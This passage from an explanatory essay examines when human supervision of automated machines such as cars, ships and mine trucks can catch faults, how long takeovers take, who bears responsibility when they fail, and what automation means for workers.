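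Five experts are too few to support firm conclusions. The statistics also appear to treat the 108 interventions as independent, although each person made four, so the differences between groups are less certain than they look.

Software can help people take over. In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) gave 92 people, mostly chemical engineering students, three faults to handle in a simulated formaldehyde plant. In one, the pressure control failed, and in another, the gas supply to a tank failed. In the hardest, a cooling fault set off a flood of alarms, and participants had to spend 18 minutes keeping the reactor from overheating.

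One group of operators had an AI system that detected faults early, explained the likely consequences and listed the steps to take. In the two simpler faults, this group reacted and recovered faster than a group without the AI. The AI helped least in the hardest fault, where the only significant difference was that the group using it acknowledged more alarms. With little more than 20 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit from the AI. When Amazu and colleagues compared two other groups, a simpler aid that filtered out unimportant alarms did reduce errors in the hardest fault.

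### How long people need to take over

Most data on takeover times come from car drivers. Across the studies reviewed in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), drivers took an average of 2.72 seconds to take over after a request, but the averages of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Two cars tested in *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (2025) warned their drivers only about half a second before leaving the lane.

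A supervisor usually has more time to take over a ship. *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover* (Wróbel, Formela and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 47 ship's masters about being called to the bridge by a junior officer, which resembles being called by an automatic ship. In their most stressful emergencies, the masters remembered taking an average of 3.1 minutes to arrive and understand the situation, and having 8.1 minutes before it was too late. These figures rely on memory, and the averages can hide the cases that matter most, since some masters said they needed up to 10 minutes in an emergency. An automatic ship would also have no officer to explain what was wrong. Of the 37 masters who described a most stressful call, 27 said the officer's handover had been fully effective, but only 18 said this of the bridge alarms.

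*Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels* (Veitch, Alsos and colleagues, 2024) directly measured how well 32 people supervised simulated ships. They did worse with 20 seconds to act than with 60, and with three ships than with one. Half an hour of passive monitoring bored them more than five minutes did but barely affected their performance. That last result is mildly encouraging, but Bainbridge thought people could watch effectively for no more than half an hour, and real shifts are much longer.

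### When a human check is worth having

A supervisor can prevent damage only by acting before it becomes irreversible. A supervisor who needs 8 seconds to notice a fault and act will be too late if the damage becomes irreversible after 5 seconds, but may prevent it if that takes 10 minutes.

Time is not enough by itself. The supervisor must also have information that reveals the fault, and be able to do something about it. A rough formula combines these conditions:

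$$\text{share of faults caught} = t \times i \times a$$

Here *t* is the share of faults that leave enough time, *i* the share of those that the supervisor recognises, and *a* the share of recognised faults that the supervisor is able to correct, and does. With invented numbers:

| Situation | *t* | *i* | *a* | Caught per 100 faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds available, 8 needed | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
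| 10 minutes available, separate camera | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 81 |
| 10 minutes available, only the machine's own data | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 9 |
| 10 minutes available, separate camera, no way to send commands | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

Response times vary, so in practice *t* is rarely exactly zero. If one supervisor in ten reacted within 5 seconds, the result in the top row would rise to 8. In two earlier cases a different condition was missing. Ground staff saw DART burning too much fuel nearly three hours before it crashed but could not send it a command. The X-15's pilot could have lowered the gain by hand, but he had only seconds to act and no instrument to show that he needed to.

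Designers can often increase the warning time, for example by lowering the machine's speed. A mine truck travelling at 50 km/h reaches a hazard 70 metres ahead in 5 seconds. At 20 km/h it takes nearly 13 seconds, so a supervisor who needs 8 seconds to react still has about 26 metres in which to stop the truck. However, the lower speed also slows haulage.

Independent information is harder to provide because people tend to accept what a machine reports about itself. In *Do Not Adjust Your Set!*, Bogg and Birrell (2026) had 24 people monitor simulated driverless vehicles through video feeds, stopwatches and status messages. Participants intervened 92% of the time when a vehicle asked for help and stayed out 94% of the time when it did not. That is good supervision if the vehicle judges its own condition correctly. However, most of the stops without a request needed no help, so the 94% does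 not show how often people would overlook a vehicle that wrongly reported that all was well. Participants did not follow the display blindly, and became more likely to intervene when an expected amber warning failed to appear during a long stop, whether or not the vehicle needed help.

The number of machines each person supervises affects both time and attention. *Overloaded, underloaded or in control* (2025) reports that people in the same experiment monitored best with five to seven vehicles and intervened needlessly with only three. *What Is Worse than a Back-Seat Driver?*, a review of remote operation, notes that some companies propose one operator for more than 30 vehicles. An operator with that many could hardly study each video feed and would have to rely on the vehicles to signal when they need help.

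The formula leaves out the harm that needless interventions can cause. Suppose a machine makes 10,000 decisions, 10 of them harmful, and a supervisor stops eight of the harmful ones but also overrides 1% of the good ones, or about 100. If five of these needless interventions cause harm, supervision still reduces the harmful outcomes from 10 to seven, but if 10 do, it increases them to 12. Topcu, Bliss and colleagues (2020) likewise warn in *Assured Autonomy* that coordination between a machine and its operator can itself cause failures.

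### Who answers for the machine

If nobody could have stepped in, it may seem that nobody can fairly be blamed. Matthias reached this conclusion about learning machines in general, and the philosopher Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). Sparrow argued that the programmer could not predict what the weapon would do, the commander could not control what it did, and punishing the machine would be meaningless. He thought a just war requires someone to be responsible for its deaths, so he concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

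The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish worried that when an automated system fails, people will blame whoever was nearest. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compared the system's operator to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The operator absorbs the blame, which protects the system and its makers.

A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 shows how a human supervisor can fail to catch a machine's mistake. An Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The software had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian, and the car's built-in emergency braking was off while Uber's software drove. The operator had been looking at a phone. The US National Transportation Safety Board blamed the operator's inattention, but also criticised Uber for poor safety management and for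 doing too little about operator complacency. Uber had earlier cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

Uber's operator could see the road, had a brake and probably had enough time to use it, so some of the blame was deserved. But Uber had given one person a long, monotonous monitoring task of the kind Bainbridge had warned about 35 years earlier. Blaming a supervisor for missing a fault is fair only to the extent that they had the time, information and power to correct it. If they lacked one of these because of how the job was designed, the person who designed it deserves more of the blame.

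Other philosophers reject the idea that responsibility disappears. Deborah Johnson argues in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015) that whether a responsibility gap opens depends on how people choose to assign responsibility, not just on the technology's complexity. In *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (2018), Sven Nyholm treats such machines as working under the authority of people who can monitor them, stop them and change their design. He concludes that these people therefore remain responsible.

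These replies are convincing for most of the machines in the earlier cases. People chose DART's gain, and people were supposed to lower the speed limit at Jimblebar when it rained. The replies are weaker for a machine that keeps learning where nobody can supervise it. A manufacturer or owner can still have a duty to explain what happened, compensate the victims and withdraw the machine, even if it was not at fault for the particular error. Similarly, dog owners can owe compensation for a bite they did not foresee. These duties may not satisfy someone who wants a person to blame, but they give the people who profit from a machine a reason to make it safe.

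### What workers have at stake

The most obvious benefit for workers is safety. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues note that taking operators off drill rigs spares them dust, vibration and the risk of an accident. But people who still work near the machines may see the risks differently, as the union at Escondida did.

Jobs are a separate concern. Keeping 30 haul trucks running around the clock takes about 120 drivers if each works 42 hours a week. Driverless trucks need controllers and technicians, but a mine would save little on wages if it had to employ as many of them as it did drivers. Evans (2026) reports in *How autonomous vehicle fleets are reshaping Australia's mining workforce* that companies are redefining jobs and retraining workers. Driverless trucks spare drivers the dangers of the haul road, but those who lose their jobs instead of moving to the control room may not think the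 added safety is worth the lost wage.

The jobs that remain can be worse in other ways. *Autonomy for whom?*, a study from Luleå University of Technology in Sweden, found that driverless haulage made mining safer but left operators more isolated, with a wider range of tasks. Bainbridge thought that monitoring without the chance to practise was one of the worst jobs because it combined boredom with heavy responsibility. At one automated plant, operators switched the process to manual at night unless managers were present. This gave the operators practice they would need in an emergency.

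Workers therefore have good reason to want a say in how many machines each person supervises, how often they practise taking over and whether they can stop a machine without being punished for lost production. Supervisors need that protection to be able to act, because fear of punishment can deter them from pressing a stop button. A 1989 EU directive requires employers to consult workers or their representatives about how new technology will affect health and safety. It does not give workers a veto, so an employer can listen to their objections and still assign 30 vehicles to one operator if the arrangement meets other safety laws.
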